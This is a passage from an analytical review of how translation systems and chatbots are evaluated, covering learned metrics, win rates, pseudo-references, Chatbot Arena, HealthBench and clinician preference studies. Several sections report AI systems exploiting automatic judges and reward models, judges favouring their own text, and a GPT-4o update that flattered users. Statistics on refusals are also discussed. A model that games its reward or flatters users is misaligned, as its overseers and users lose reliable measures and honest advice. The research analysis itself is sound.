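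Measured with a second metric whose errors are equally large but unrelated, the average gain would be the true 2.1 points. But if the two metrics' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gain on the second metric will be 6.7 × (4 + 0.5 × 9)/13, or 4.4 points, more than twice the true gain. Learned translation metrics probably do share errors, because they often have similar designs and training data. The true gain is also measured from an average random sample, which is usually worse than a greedy translation, so the chosen translation could still be worse than a greedy one.

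Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct the scores. Their program learns to predict COMET's score from several other metrics, using translations that COMET hasn't influenced, and then substitutes the prediction for the real score. Most of the problem remained when they tested this on WMT's 2024 data. Soft pairwise accuracy rose only from 0.8277 to 0.8278 for all comparisons with the tuned system, and from 0.678 to 0.685 for comparisons with other strong systems.

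### WMT's automatic ranking and the human one

WMT had too many entries in 2025 for people to score them all, so the organisers first ranked them automatically. For most language pairs they combined five scores: two from learned metrics that use references, one from a quality-estimation metric, and two from language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, which judged translations using the same prompt, GEMBA. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that this ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose their output. They had included GEMBA partly to reduce that bias, but some teams had already used it as a training reward.

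The human scores confirmed the warning. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later scored. In the human scores, it came first among the machines only for English–Korean, and its median place was fourth. Its developers had trained it with GEMBA, running on a different model, and with a larger version of one of the ranking's metrics. Kocmi and colleagues think this may explain the discrepancy.

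A fourth-place median is still impressive for such a small system, so the training probably helped. Cohere's Command A allows a cleaner comparison, because WMT tested both its ordinary form and a version adapted for the contest with preference training and MBR decoding. Eight language pairs have human scores for both versions. The adapted version had a better automatic rank in all eight and a better human score in six. The table shows four of the pairs. An automatic rank of 1 is best, and the human scores are out of 100.

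| Language pair | Automatic rank, ordinary | Automatic rank, adapted | Human score, ordinary | Human score, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

The adaptation seems to have helped in most languages, but a better automatic rank did not guarantee that it had. In Egyptian Arabic, many systems wrote standard Arabic instead, which probably explains the collapse there. Of the five automatic scorers, only GPT-4.1 rated the ordinary version higher, by 80.0 to 75.4, and the other four outweighed it.

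### Length as a route to wins

Models can also raise their win rates by writing longer answers, a well-known shortcut. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, who added the length correction to AlpacaEval, demonstrated this by changing only the instructions to GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's baseline model. Against its own ordinary answers, it won 22.9 per cent of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3 per cent when told to be verbose.

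Their correction is a logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of winning depends on several factors at once. For each model, it fits

P(win on instruction x) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(d/σ) + ψ × γₓ)

where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The first term, θ, is the model's general advantage over the anchor. In the second, d is the difference in length between the two answers, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so an extremely long answer counts for little more than a long one. The last term allows for the difficulty of the instruction. To get the length-controlled win rate, the software sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted chances over all instructions.

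Suppose a model is as good as the anchor, so that θ is 0, and ignore the difficulty term. If φ is 0.8 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer, its predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.8 × 0.76), or about 65 per cent. Without the length term it is 50 per cent.

The correction narrowed the range of scores across the concise and verbose versions of GPT-4 Turbo to 41.9–51.6 per cent. It also raised the leaderboard's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. People like longer answers too. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that always choosing the longer answer matched the voter's choice in 65.1 per cent of a sample of Chatbot Arena votes. AlpacaEval's judge probably rewarded length even more than these voters did, since removing the effect of length brought the leaderboard closer to their preferences.

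The regression doesn't separate padding from useful detail, so a model whose longer answers are better may score lower than it should. It also doesn't correct for other ways to raise the score, such as attractive formatting. Researchers have shown that a model giving the same uninformative answer to every request can get a high win rate from an automatic judge.

### When the judge is also the trainer

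Alignment researchers often train a model on one automatic judge's preferences and then report a win rate from another. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues showed, using summaries of Reddit posts, that training against a reward model can go too far. As they trained models harder against it, labellers at first preferred the new summaries, but then their ratings fell while the reward model's scores kept rising. When the team instead used ROUGE to pick the best of many summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level.

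Using a different judge for the final test helps only if that judge makes different mistakes. Pombal and colleagues used two language-model judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, to choose Chinese–English translations. Each judge scored its own choices much higher than greedy translations, and the other judge's choices slightly higher. COMET and chrF scored both sets below greedy translations. No person checked these outputs, but the pattern matches the one human raters found in MetricX's choices.

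Translation teams now also use pairwise comparisons to choose their output. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates eight translations with each of two models. Gemini 3.5 Flash compares the translations in pairs, and the system outputs the one with the best win-loss record.

They first tested this on translations from 2025 that people had already scored. Choosing at random among eight translations would find the best one 12.5 per cent of the time. For English–Russian, the learned metrics with reported results found it 11 to 17.5 per cent of the time, and Gemini found it 36 per cent of the time. Language models may therefore be better than the older metrics at choosing translations, at least in this language pair. The advantage was much smaller for English–Chinese. But using a Gemini judge to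 score the resulting system would have the same problem as using COMET to score translations that COMET had chosen.

### BLEU as a training reward

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang and colleagues got good results using BLEU as a reward for training a chatbot, although earlier attempts to train language systems on it had often led to unstable training or worse output.

They first checked whether BLEU could predict Chatbot Arena votes, using strong language models to write the references. With five references per request, voters had chosen the answer with the higher BLEU score 74.2 per cent of the time. A reward model with 27 billion parameters matched the voters' choices 75.6 or 77.6 per cent of the time (the paper gives both figures). BLEU's accuracy depended on the quality of the references. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave over 72 per cent, but one from a very small model gave 60.9 per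 cent, which is worse than always picking the longer answer.

They then trained three small models on 5,000 requests, mostly writing tasks. For each request the model wrote eight answers, and training made the answers with above-average BLEU scores more likely and the others less likely. About half the references came from people and half from language models. For comparison, they also trained the same models with a reward model and, separately, by imitating the references. The table gives the average score on four benchmarks, including both versions of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

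| Model | Before training | Imitation | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

As a training reward, BLEU did nearly as well as the reward model on one Qwen model, worse on the other, and slightly better on Llama, where plain imitation did best. Random rewards barely improved the larger Qwen model (it scored 35.3), so the gains from BLEU weren't just a side effect of extra training. The 7B model trained with BLEU also scored higher on an automatic fact-checking measure than the models it was compared with on two of three question sets.

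The human evidence is thinner. Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. The first judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the reward-trained model's in 67.5 per cent of cases, and the second in 52.5 per cent. Because these figures include ties, the second may have preferred the reward-trained model overall.

### What makes tuning harmful

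BLEU usually measures translation quality less accurately than COMET, so the metric's general accuracy can't explain why tuning worked in one case and failed in the other. A more important factor is whether a system can easily raise its score without improving the answer. A wrong year barely lowers a COMET score. Under BLEU, padding lowers precision and omissions trigger the brevity penalty, so the surest way to score well is to write something close to the reference.

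That helps only while the reference is better than what the model would write on its own. The models in *BLEUBERI* were small, and many of their references came from stronger models or from people, so the result may not hold for the leading models.

The amount of searching also matters. Setting a dozen weights or choosing training data gives a system fewer chances to exploit a metric's mistakes than picking the best of 128 outputs for every passage. Long training against a reward model can also exploit the model's mistakes, as the Reddit summaries showed.

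Tuning can also improve a system while making its score misleading. In the example with 20 candidates, choosing by the metric raised quality by a worthwhile 2.1 points over an average candidate, but it would be wrong to report the gain as 6.7.

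## Can human references be replaced or dropped?

Human references are expensive and contain mistakes, and the best systems now often outscore them. Kim and colleagues subtitled their paper "Human References Are No Longer the Best Translation, and Metrics Do Not Notice". Lavie and colleagues, reporting on WMT's 2025 evaluation task, ended their subtitle with "References Still Help". Both can be true because a reference can be worse than a system's translation and still give a metric useful information about the source text's meaning.

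### Metrics with and without a reference

The cleanest test is to run the same metric on the same translations with and without the reference. The table gives four such comparisons. Those for TASER and MetricX-25 use WMT's 2025 data from 14 language pairs. Those for MetricX-24 and PEAR use 2024 data from three pairs and come from *PEAR* (2026), which introduced the PEAR metric. A score of 1 would mean full agreement with people.

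| Metric | Whole systems, with reference | Whole systems, without | Single passages, with reference | Single passages, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASER | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.549 | 0.499 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.727 | 0.681 | 0.539 | 0.524 |
| MetricX-24 (1.2 billion parameters) | 0.840 | 0.806 | 0.570 | 0.561 |
| PEAR (560 million parameters) | 0.815 | 0.812 | 0.590 | 0.590 |

Adding a reference never made results worse, but it helped PEAR very little, and most of the other gains were modest. A good judge without a reference can therefore do better than a weaker metric with one. In 2025, GPT-4.1 without a reference ranked whole systems as well as TASER did with one.

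References mattered more on single passages. The three best metrics there in 2025 were YiSi-1 (0.558), chrF (0.554) and BERTScore (0.553), which all compare the output with a reference and were not trained on human scores. Claude 4, judging without a reference, scored 0.833 for whole systems but only 0.352 for passages. Lavie and colleagues were surprised that such simple metrics did so well and couldn't fully explain it. They suggest the harder and more varied test set may have contributed, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

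Language models also have trouble finding the errors in a translation. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that, on WMT's 2025 texts, two people agreed with each other about where the errors were significantly more than models agreed with people. But even fairly small models may be enough to rank translation systems. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, reports highly competitive system-level results from open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

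Lavie and colleagues also checked how much a poor reference hurts. They compared the language pairs where annotators ranked the human reference alone in first place with three where it ranked low (English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German). Agreement with human judgments of whole systems was 0.152 lower for chrF in the second group, and 0.043 lower for COMET-22. Several small language models, which never saw a reference, did up to 0.2 better in the second group. The references can't have caused that improvement. It's more likely that small models did better because the second group contains only widely used languages, which they handle better. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the reference, although the large drop for chrF fits what happened with WMT's faulty Chinese–English reference in 2023.

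### PEAR compares two translations

Most quality-estimation metrics score one translation at a time. PEAR takes the source and two translations together and predicts the difference in quality between the translations. If people scored the translations 80 and 65, PEAR should predict 15, or −15 if their order is reversed. Training also penalizes PEAR when reversing the order doesn't reverse the sign of its prediction.

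The researchers tested whether comparison itself helps by training an ordinary single-translation metric on the same data with the same underlying network. It scored 0.800 for whole systems and 0.572 for passages, compared with 0.809 and 0.579 for PEAR. PEAR's advantage is small, but it also appeared with a larger network and with extra training data.

*PEAR* reports that its metric outperforms reference-based metrics such as COMET-22. PEAR's average over passages and whole systems was higher than COMET-22's, but it was ahead only on passages (0.590 to 0.554) and behind on whole systems (0.812 to 0.824). A researcher who has a decent reference and wants to rank systems might still prefer COMET-22.

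PEAR can also compare each system's output with a single fixed translation, which avoids comparing every pair of systems. The researchers tried the human reference and the outputs of six translation systems as the fixed translation. One of the six systems was very poor, with an average MQM penalty of 13.46 in English–German, compared with 3.62 for Llama 3 70B. PEAR's position among the metrics stayed largely the same whichever translation they used.

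A win rate depends much more on its anchor, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed. The difference probably comes from what each method records. PEAR's network gives each translation a value u and subtracts one from the other. If R is the fixed translation, the difference between systems A and B is

(u_A − u_R) − (u_B − u_R) = u_A − u_B

so R cancels out. The cancellation is only approximate, because the network reads both texts together and u_R can change with the text beside it. Suppose A beats a weak anchor by 9 points and B beats it by 7. PEAR puts A ahead by 2, but a win rate counts one win each. A preference benchmark could rely less on its choice of anchor if its judge could measure the size of each win accurately. PEAR had human scores to learn those sizes from, which chatbot benchmarks usually lack.

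### WMT's choice for 2026

WMT's annotators judge translations against the source text, so they don't need a reference. But WMT had been using metrics, which do need one, to decide which systems people would score. For its 2026 translation task, WMT (2026) planned to have people score every system except obviously broken ones, and to publish no preliminary automatic ranking. It also encouraged translators to produce references by correcting machine output (post-editing), and announced that many language pairs would have no human reference.

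WMT (2026) made references optional in the companion task for metrics. It released Czech–Ukrainian without references and planned to analyse that pair separately, because some metrics can't run without them. In a new subtask, programs identify translations that are good enough to publish without further human work. Reference-based metrics are no use for this in practice, because newly translated texts don't have references.

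WMT's contrastive evaluation can include a human translation as another competitor. Zouhar and colleagues ran an English–Japanese trial on ten translations, one of them human. The human translation came fifth, with 75.5 points, when annotators saw one translation at a time, and third, with 81.3, when they saw three. The change in rank could be chance, since the trial used only 97 passages and the scores were close. But the annotators judged the same text both times, so the change is still a reason to treat a human translation's exact rank with caution.

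Post-editing a machine translation is cheaper than translating from scratch and can remove the machine's worst mistakes. But an editor usually keeps much of the draft's wording, so scoring against a post-edited reference favours the system that wrote the draft and similar systems.

WMT did obtain some human translations made from scratch. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of WMT's 2026 scores, found that these had the highest average score of any entry. Post-edited translations came eighth when the researchers averaged over passages and second when they averaged over documents. Human translations covered only six of the 16 language pairs in the analysis, so these ranks don't compare all entries on the same texts, but they give no sign that post-editing produced better references than translating from scratch.

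### References built from machine output

The other ten language pairs in Kanojia and colleagues' study had no human reference. The researchers built pseudo-references for all 16 so they could check the method on the six pairs that had human translations.

Two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and five open models, including the specialised translation models TranslateGemma and HY-MT, translated 3,277 documents. Most were given several prompts. The simplest prompt contained only WMT's instructions, and others added a request to analyse the source first, example translations, or a description of the video or screenshot that came with the text. This gave 26 combinations of model and prompt. Three quality-estimation metrics, MetricX-24, CometKiwi and xCOMET, then scored about 80,000 candidate translations.

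The first selection method ranked each document's candidates by MetricX-24 and by CometKiwi, and chose the one with the best average rank. A language-identification program flagged 154 of the 3,277 chosen documents as in the wrong language. Nine of these were correct Indonesian that the program had mistaken for Malay, leaving 145 real failures. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, and of the 198 meant to be in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian.

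In one case, the source was dialogue from an old film, and the instructions named Kazakh as the target language. The open model EuroLLM answered in fluent Russian. Its output scored higher than every other candidate on all three metrics, so no combination of the three scores could have rejected it.

Choosing the candidate that agreed best with the others reduced the number of flagged documents, but only to 87, because several models had made the same mistake and their translations therefore agreed. Asking GPT-5.5 to correct the chosen translations reduced the number to 19, of which 18 were the Indonesian false alarms. But GPT-5.5 changed more than 98 per cent of the documents, although the problem affected fewer than 5 per cent.

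The final method builds the language check into the selection. It converts each candidate's MetricX-24 score into a standardised score F, which measures how far the candidate is above or below the average for that document. If the identification program thinks the candidate is in the wrong language, with confidence p, then

final score = F − 3p

The Russian film dialogue had an F of 0.82, but the program classified it as Russian with certainty, so its final score was 0.82 − 3 = −2.18. A Kazakh translation by Gemini won with 0.71. The program flagged no documents in the final set.

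### How good were the pseudo-references?

Choosing the right language is an easy test. Kanojia and colleagues used WMT's human scores from 2025 to test how well the three metrics could choose between translations. Given two translations of the same passage, the metrics picked the one that people preferred only 56 to 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Any single choice of reference is therefore unreliable, even if the choices are slightly better than random over thousands of documents.

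WMT's annotators later scored the finished pseudo-references as if they were another system. On passages that also had a human translation made from scratch, the pseudo-references averaged 78.0 out of 100 and the human translations 83.7. The gap was largest for speech, at about 14 points.

The quality of the pseudo-references depended heavily on which model had written the chosen translation. When it was GPT-5.5 or Gemini, the pseudo-references were at most 2.1 points behind each of the six strongest systems in the contest, and ahead of two. When it was an open model, they were 14 to 17 points behind all six. Gemini's own entry scored almost the same on both groups of documents, so the second group wasn't harder. MetricX-24 had given higher scores to translations that people thought were much worse. Kanojia and colleagues had warned that developers may have tuned some of the candidate models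 on the same family of metrics. That could explain those scores, but they didn't test it.

Even so, the pseudo-references ranked systems well. The researchers scored 30 systems with chrF on 1,363 passages, first against the pseudo-references and then against the human translations. Kendall's tau with the human ranking was 0.83 for the pseudo-references and 0.82 for the human translations. The difference amounts to about two of the 435 pairs of systems, so the two kinds of reference were equally useful.

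This is encouraging, particularly since chrF lost much of its accuracy with machine-written references in Vamvas and colleagues' test. But the result covers only one metric and only language pairs with human translations, which excludes Kazakh, Belarusian and Armenian, where selection in the wrong language had been worst. Over all 16 pairs and 38 systems, the tau for the pseudo-references fell to 0.63. People scored different passages for different systems, which may explain part of the drop, but there were no human references for the full set to show how much.

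The 0.83 also hides an error that matters to one competitor. GPT-5.5 had written 23 per cent of the pseudo-references, and its contest entry got the highest chrF score against them. Human judges put it eighth. A calculation shows how large this advantage can be. Suppose two systems would each score 60 against an independent reference. One of them wrote 23 per cent of the references and scores 85 on those documents, since its new translations resemble its old ones. Its overall score is

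0.77 × 60 + 0.23 × 85 = 65.8

so it leads an equally good rival by almost 6 points. Tau barely registers this, because moving one system up seven places reverses only seven of the 435 pairs.

No single model wrote more than a quarter of the references, which limited the damage, and the researchers published the source of each one so that others can exclude any model's texts. Kanojia and colleagues estimate that using only GPT-5.5 and Gemini would have raised the average human score of the pseudo-references from about 76 to 81, but the references would have been less independent because two likely competitors would have written all of them.

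### Model-written anchors and self-preference

The anchors in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are also machine-written substitutes for human answers, but a chatbot is scored on how often its answers are preferred to the anchor's, not on how similar they are. A translation system that writes like the pseudo-reference therefore gets a high similarity score, while a chatbot that writes like the anchor has its win rate pulled towards 50 per cent, because many of the comparisons are close.

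A model used as the judge can bring the advantage back by favouring its own text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that models such as GPT-4 could tell their own summaries of news articles from those of other models and people more often than chance. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at recognising their own text, the models' preference for it rose or fell too, which suggests that recognition contributes to the preference. As in Laurito and colleagues' tests, human verdicts on the same pairs are needed to tell bias from a real difference in quality.

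Suppose the judge and the anchor are the same model, as in AlpacaEval 2, and the judge wrongly gives the anchor one in ten of the contests that a challenger should win. A challenger that should win 60 per cent of its contests then wins 54 per cent, and one that should win 50 per cent wins 45. Their order stays the same, but a score of 50 per cent no longer means that a challenger is as good as the anchor. The ranking changes if the judge favours some of the challengers, as GPT-4.1 may have done when it put seven OpenAI models at the top of Arena-Hard, and replacing the anchor wouldn't correct that.

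A model can write an anchor cheaply for any request, but beating that anchor gives no direct evidence of how the winner compares with a person.

### Chatbot Arena does without an anchor

Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes on answers to their own requests, without a reference or a fixed set of questions. No single answer can distort the whole ranking, and the site can add stronger models without choosing a new anchor.

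However, each rating depends on which models are compared and how often, and Zouhar and colleagues point out that these ratings are harder to interpret than a plain average. The requests also change over time, so nobody can rerun last year's test under the same conditions.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes more serious distortions. Some developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. The researchers counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of many noisy ratings inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so some of the increase in the published rating would reflect a better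 model.

Access to votes was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2 per cent of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 per cent. Developers can train on this data. When the researchers added Chatbot Arena data to a model's training, the model's win rate more than doubled on Arena-Hard, which draws its prompts from the same site. Chatbot Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and argued that a developer who chooses to submit more versions isn't treating the others unfairly. That may be a fair reply about access, but publishing only the best score still gives a developer a statistical advantage.

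Llama 4 also showed how far a model can adapt to the voters. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, optimised for conversation, and it reached second place. The version that the public could download later ranked 32nd. Users may well have enjoyed the experimental version's answers more, but its rating was a poor guide to the quality of the model they could use.

### Expert rubrics

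A rubric replaces the model answer with a list of what a good answer should contain. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. Each criterion applies to one conversation and is worth between −10 and 10 points. A typical one might give points for telling the user to seek emergency care, or deduct them for recommending an unsafe dose. A language model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria an answer meets, and

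score = points earned / total of all positive points

Suppose a conversation has positive criteria worth 10, 5 and 5 points and a negative one worth −8 for a dangerous mistake. An answer that meets the first two positive criteria but also makes that mistake scores (10 + 5 − 8) / 20, or 35 per cent. A win rate could hide the mistake if the rest of the answer was attractive enough.

The benchmark's developers also asked physicians to write answers. One group worked without an AI draft, a second could see and improve on answers from OpenAI models of September 2024, and a third could do the same with answers from models of April 2025. Physicians without drafts scored lower than the 2024 models did on their own. Physicians who saw the 2024 models' answers improved on them, but those who saw the 2025 models' answers did not.

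If HealthBench had used unaided physicians' answers as its baseline, models would have beaten it from the start. Editing machine drafts, as WMT encouraged its translators to do, would have given a better baseline in 2024, but by 2025 the editing added nothing that the rubric could measure. A rubric with many positive criteria rewards an answer that covers everything, and physicians don't normally write long replies to chatbot users. A short reply that a patient would understand and follow could lose points for what it leaves out. The comparison is good evidence that the models met more of the physicians' criteria, but weaker evidence that they gave better medical advice, because nobody measured what happened to patients.

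A rubric can credit only what its author thought of, whereas a pairwise judge can reward an unexpected insight or notice a strange tone. Writing the criteria also takes expert time for every new question, and a language model still has to decide whether an answer meets them. In HealthBench's own check, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians on these decisions about as well as physicians agreed with one another. The rubric's author therefore has as much influence as the writer of a human reference, but several differently worded answers can all earn full marks.

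## Where does the comparison with translation break down?

Experts can write a rubric only if they agree in advance on what a good answer contains. In translation, the source text determines most of this, but many requests to chatbots don't specify what the answer should contain.

### Two good answers with nothing in common

Two good answers to the same question can share no content. If someone asks, "What should I cook tonight for three friends?", one model might suggest mushroom risotto and another fish tacos, and both answers may be excellent. Two translations of a sentence may share hardly any words, but they should describe the same event, so if their content differed this much, at least one would be wrong.

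Someone judging the dinner ideas has no source text to check them against. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that evaluators of open-ended tasks have to rely on preferences, rubrics or live comparisons instead.

This changes what disagreement between judges means. When two annotators score a translation differently, one of them has often missed an error, whereas two people who disagree about dinner may just like different food. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many people's ratings of pairs of answers to the same open-ended requests, and for some pairs the votes split almost evenly across all the options. For such a pair, adding judges only gives a more precise measure of how divided people are.

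The result also depends on who judges. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven collections of preference judgments. Its program learns which features tend to distinguish the two answers in a pair, then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning at equal length. Reddit users preferred informal answers, while annotators in two other collections disliked them. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study differences in values, answers that emphasised eco-friendly options won 34 points less often, though whether that emphasis is a flaw depends on the user.

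The difference from translation is one of degree. A recipe can be wrong, for example by undercooking the chicken, and most of Arena-Hard's hard prompts involve code or mathematics, where a judge can check the answer. Good translations of a pun may also differ in content. Chang and colleagues reported that BLEU predicted Chatbot Arena votes successfully, which would be surprising if good answers usually had nothing in common. One possible reason for BLEU's success is that language models tend to give similar answers to open-ended requests, as *Artificial Hivemind* reports. If so, BLEU might do worse at predicting votes between a model's answer and a person's.

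### Different answers lose nothing, but judges still miss errors

In a preference contest, an answer that suggests risotto is not marked down for differing from an anchor that suggests tacos. The best-documented fault of translation metrics, that they penalize good wording that differs from the reference, therefore has no direct counterpart in win rates. Freitag and colleagues paraphrased the references to reduce this penalty in BLEU, but win rates don't require paraphrasing the anchor for this purpose.

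Mistakes in the reference still matter, although they usually give a model easy wins instead of lowering its score. Judges' blind spots carry over more directly. COMET, for example, barely penalised wrong numbers. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found something similar with Arena-Hard. They altered all of one model's answers in the same way and had GPT-4o mini compare them with the anchor again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13 per cent. Making the answers much shorter lowered it by 63 per cent, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96 per cent.

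Sarcasm ran through each answer, while the false fact appeared only once, so the two flaws weren't equally prominent. Newer judges may also catch more errors. Still, most users would rather have a rude answer than a wrong one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that automatic judges and reward models differed from people in their preferences for jargon, vagueness and length.

### One verdict for everything

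MQM's error types let researchers see when a system is fluent but inaccurate. A preference judgment doesn't record why the judge chose one answer over another. The preferred answer may have been more accurate, friendlier or longer, or it may have flattered the judge.

OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

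Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour had generally looked good. It had also tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. In such trials, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and usage. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. OpenAI relied on the users' reaction and released the update.

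Users' approval had also shaped the training, because the update added a reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy down. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This is OpenAI's own early account, without the test results, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update. The trial also didn't measure a win rate against a fixed anchor, but an anchor wouldn't have solved the problem, because users would still have been choosing the answer they liked. An MQM-style list of errors would have helped only if it had included flattery. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over such behaviour even when user trials look good.

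Experiments confirm that people can prefer a model that affects them badly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25 per cent more "in the right" and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and trusted it more. Each person saw only one version, but these ratings suggest that people would have preferred the sycophantic one in a direct comparison.

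How strongly people favour agreement varies between datasets, though. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to rate how much the answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user. In Chatbot Arena votes, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8 per cent, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was 10.6 points in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Agreeing was often appropriate because the user was right.

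The gap was much larger, at 23.4 points, when Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims about morals or relationships. In Community Alignment, it was −2.3 points for such claims. The Chatbot Arena figure fits Cheng and colleagues' results, since their participants were also discussing personal conflicts. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three other datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. The reward for flattery therefore varies with the request and the judges, and no single correction to a win rate would remove it.

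### Do win rates track safety and honesty?

The largest direct test comes from medicine. For *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues had clinicians in more than 28 countries make 26,804 blind comparisons of models' answers to medical questions. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to 2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. The table covers about 5,160 comparisons in which the same clinician had scored both answers.

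| The preferred answer's score | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the other answer's | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

When the harmlessness scores differed, clinicians had preferred the safer answer about 93 per cent of the time. That is much better agreement than the paper's title suggests, although clinicians may have scored an answer more generously because they preferred it.

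A more serious limitation is that a comparison shows which answer is safer, but not whether either is safe. For questions about ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, clinicians marked 89.9 per cent of answers as harmful or inaccurate, yet a comparison of two such answers still produces a winner. The model that clinicians preferred most, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0 per cent of ratings, compared with 7.2 per cent for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered different sets of questions, so this doesn't prove that GPT-OSS is more dangerous, but its rank didn't show how often it failed.

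Feuer and colleagues tested automatic judges on the same issue. They took small models already trained on one of three datasets, trained them further with DPO, and measured the changes in points.

| First training dataset | Arena-Hard win rate | Safety tests | Instruction following | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | +22.8 | +5.0 | +1.9 | −1.8 |
| Tulu | +8.1 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −1.0 |
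| UltraChat | +4.6 | +0.6 | −2.0 | −1.8 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that automatic judges' preferences don't correlate with safety, knowledge or instruction following. The table alone is too small to settle that, and the largest gain in safety came with the largest gain in win rate. But in all three cases, knowledge fell while the win rate rose. They use knowledge as a stand-in for honesty, which is imprecise because a model can know a fact and still mislead.

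Honesty also includes admitting ignorance, which users tend to dislike. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people saw an AI system's responses to 18 questions. The responses included correct answers, false answers and, in most versions of the experiment, some refusals. People recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones, but still found them more satisfying than refusals. Refusals without a reason averaged about 1.2 on a five-point satisfaction scale. Giving a reason raised this to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but made no significant difference when they were frequent.

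The questions all had known answers, so people had some reason to be annoyed by a refusal, and nobody had to act on a false answer. Even so, a preference for guesses over refusals could have a large effect on a win rate. Suppose that neither the model nor the anchor can correctly answer a fifth of the questions. The model responds that it doesn't know, the anchor guesses, and judges prefer the guess 80 per cent of the time. If the two are otherwise level, the model's win rate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 44 per cent, which is 6 points lower than if judges had no preference between the two responses.

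Raters can also penalize an answer for refusing a harmful request. On Chatbot Arena, Movva and colleagues found that refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the strongest preference they found there. Some of those refusals were probably unnecessary, but users often voted for toxic content over a refusal. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, by contrast, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests won 14 percentage points less often. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) also found that general arena votes, unlike other datasets, did little to encourage less harmful answers.

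Part of the trouble may be that people judge how a model refuses more than why. In the user study in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way a model responded explained about 22 per cent of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the response, while the user's intent explained almost none. Direct refusals got the worst ratings.

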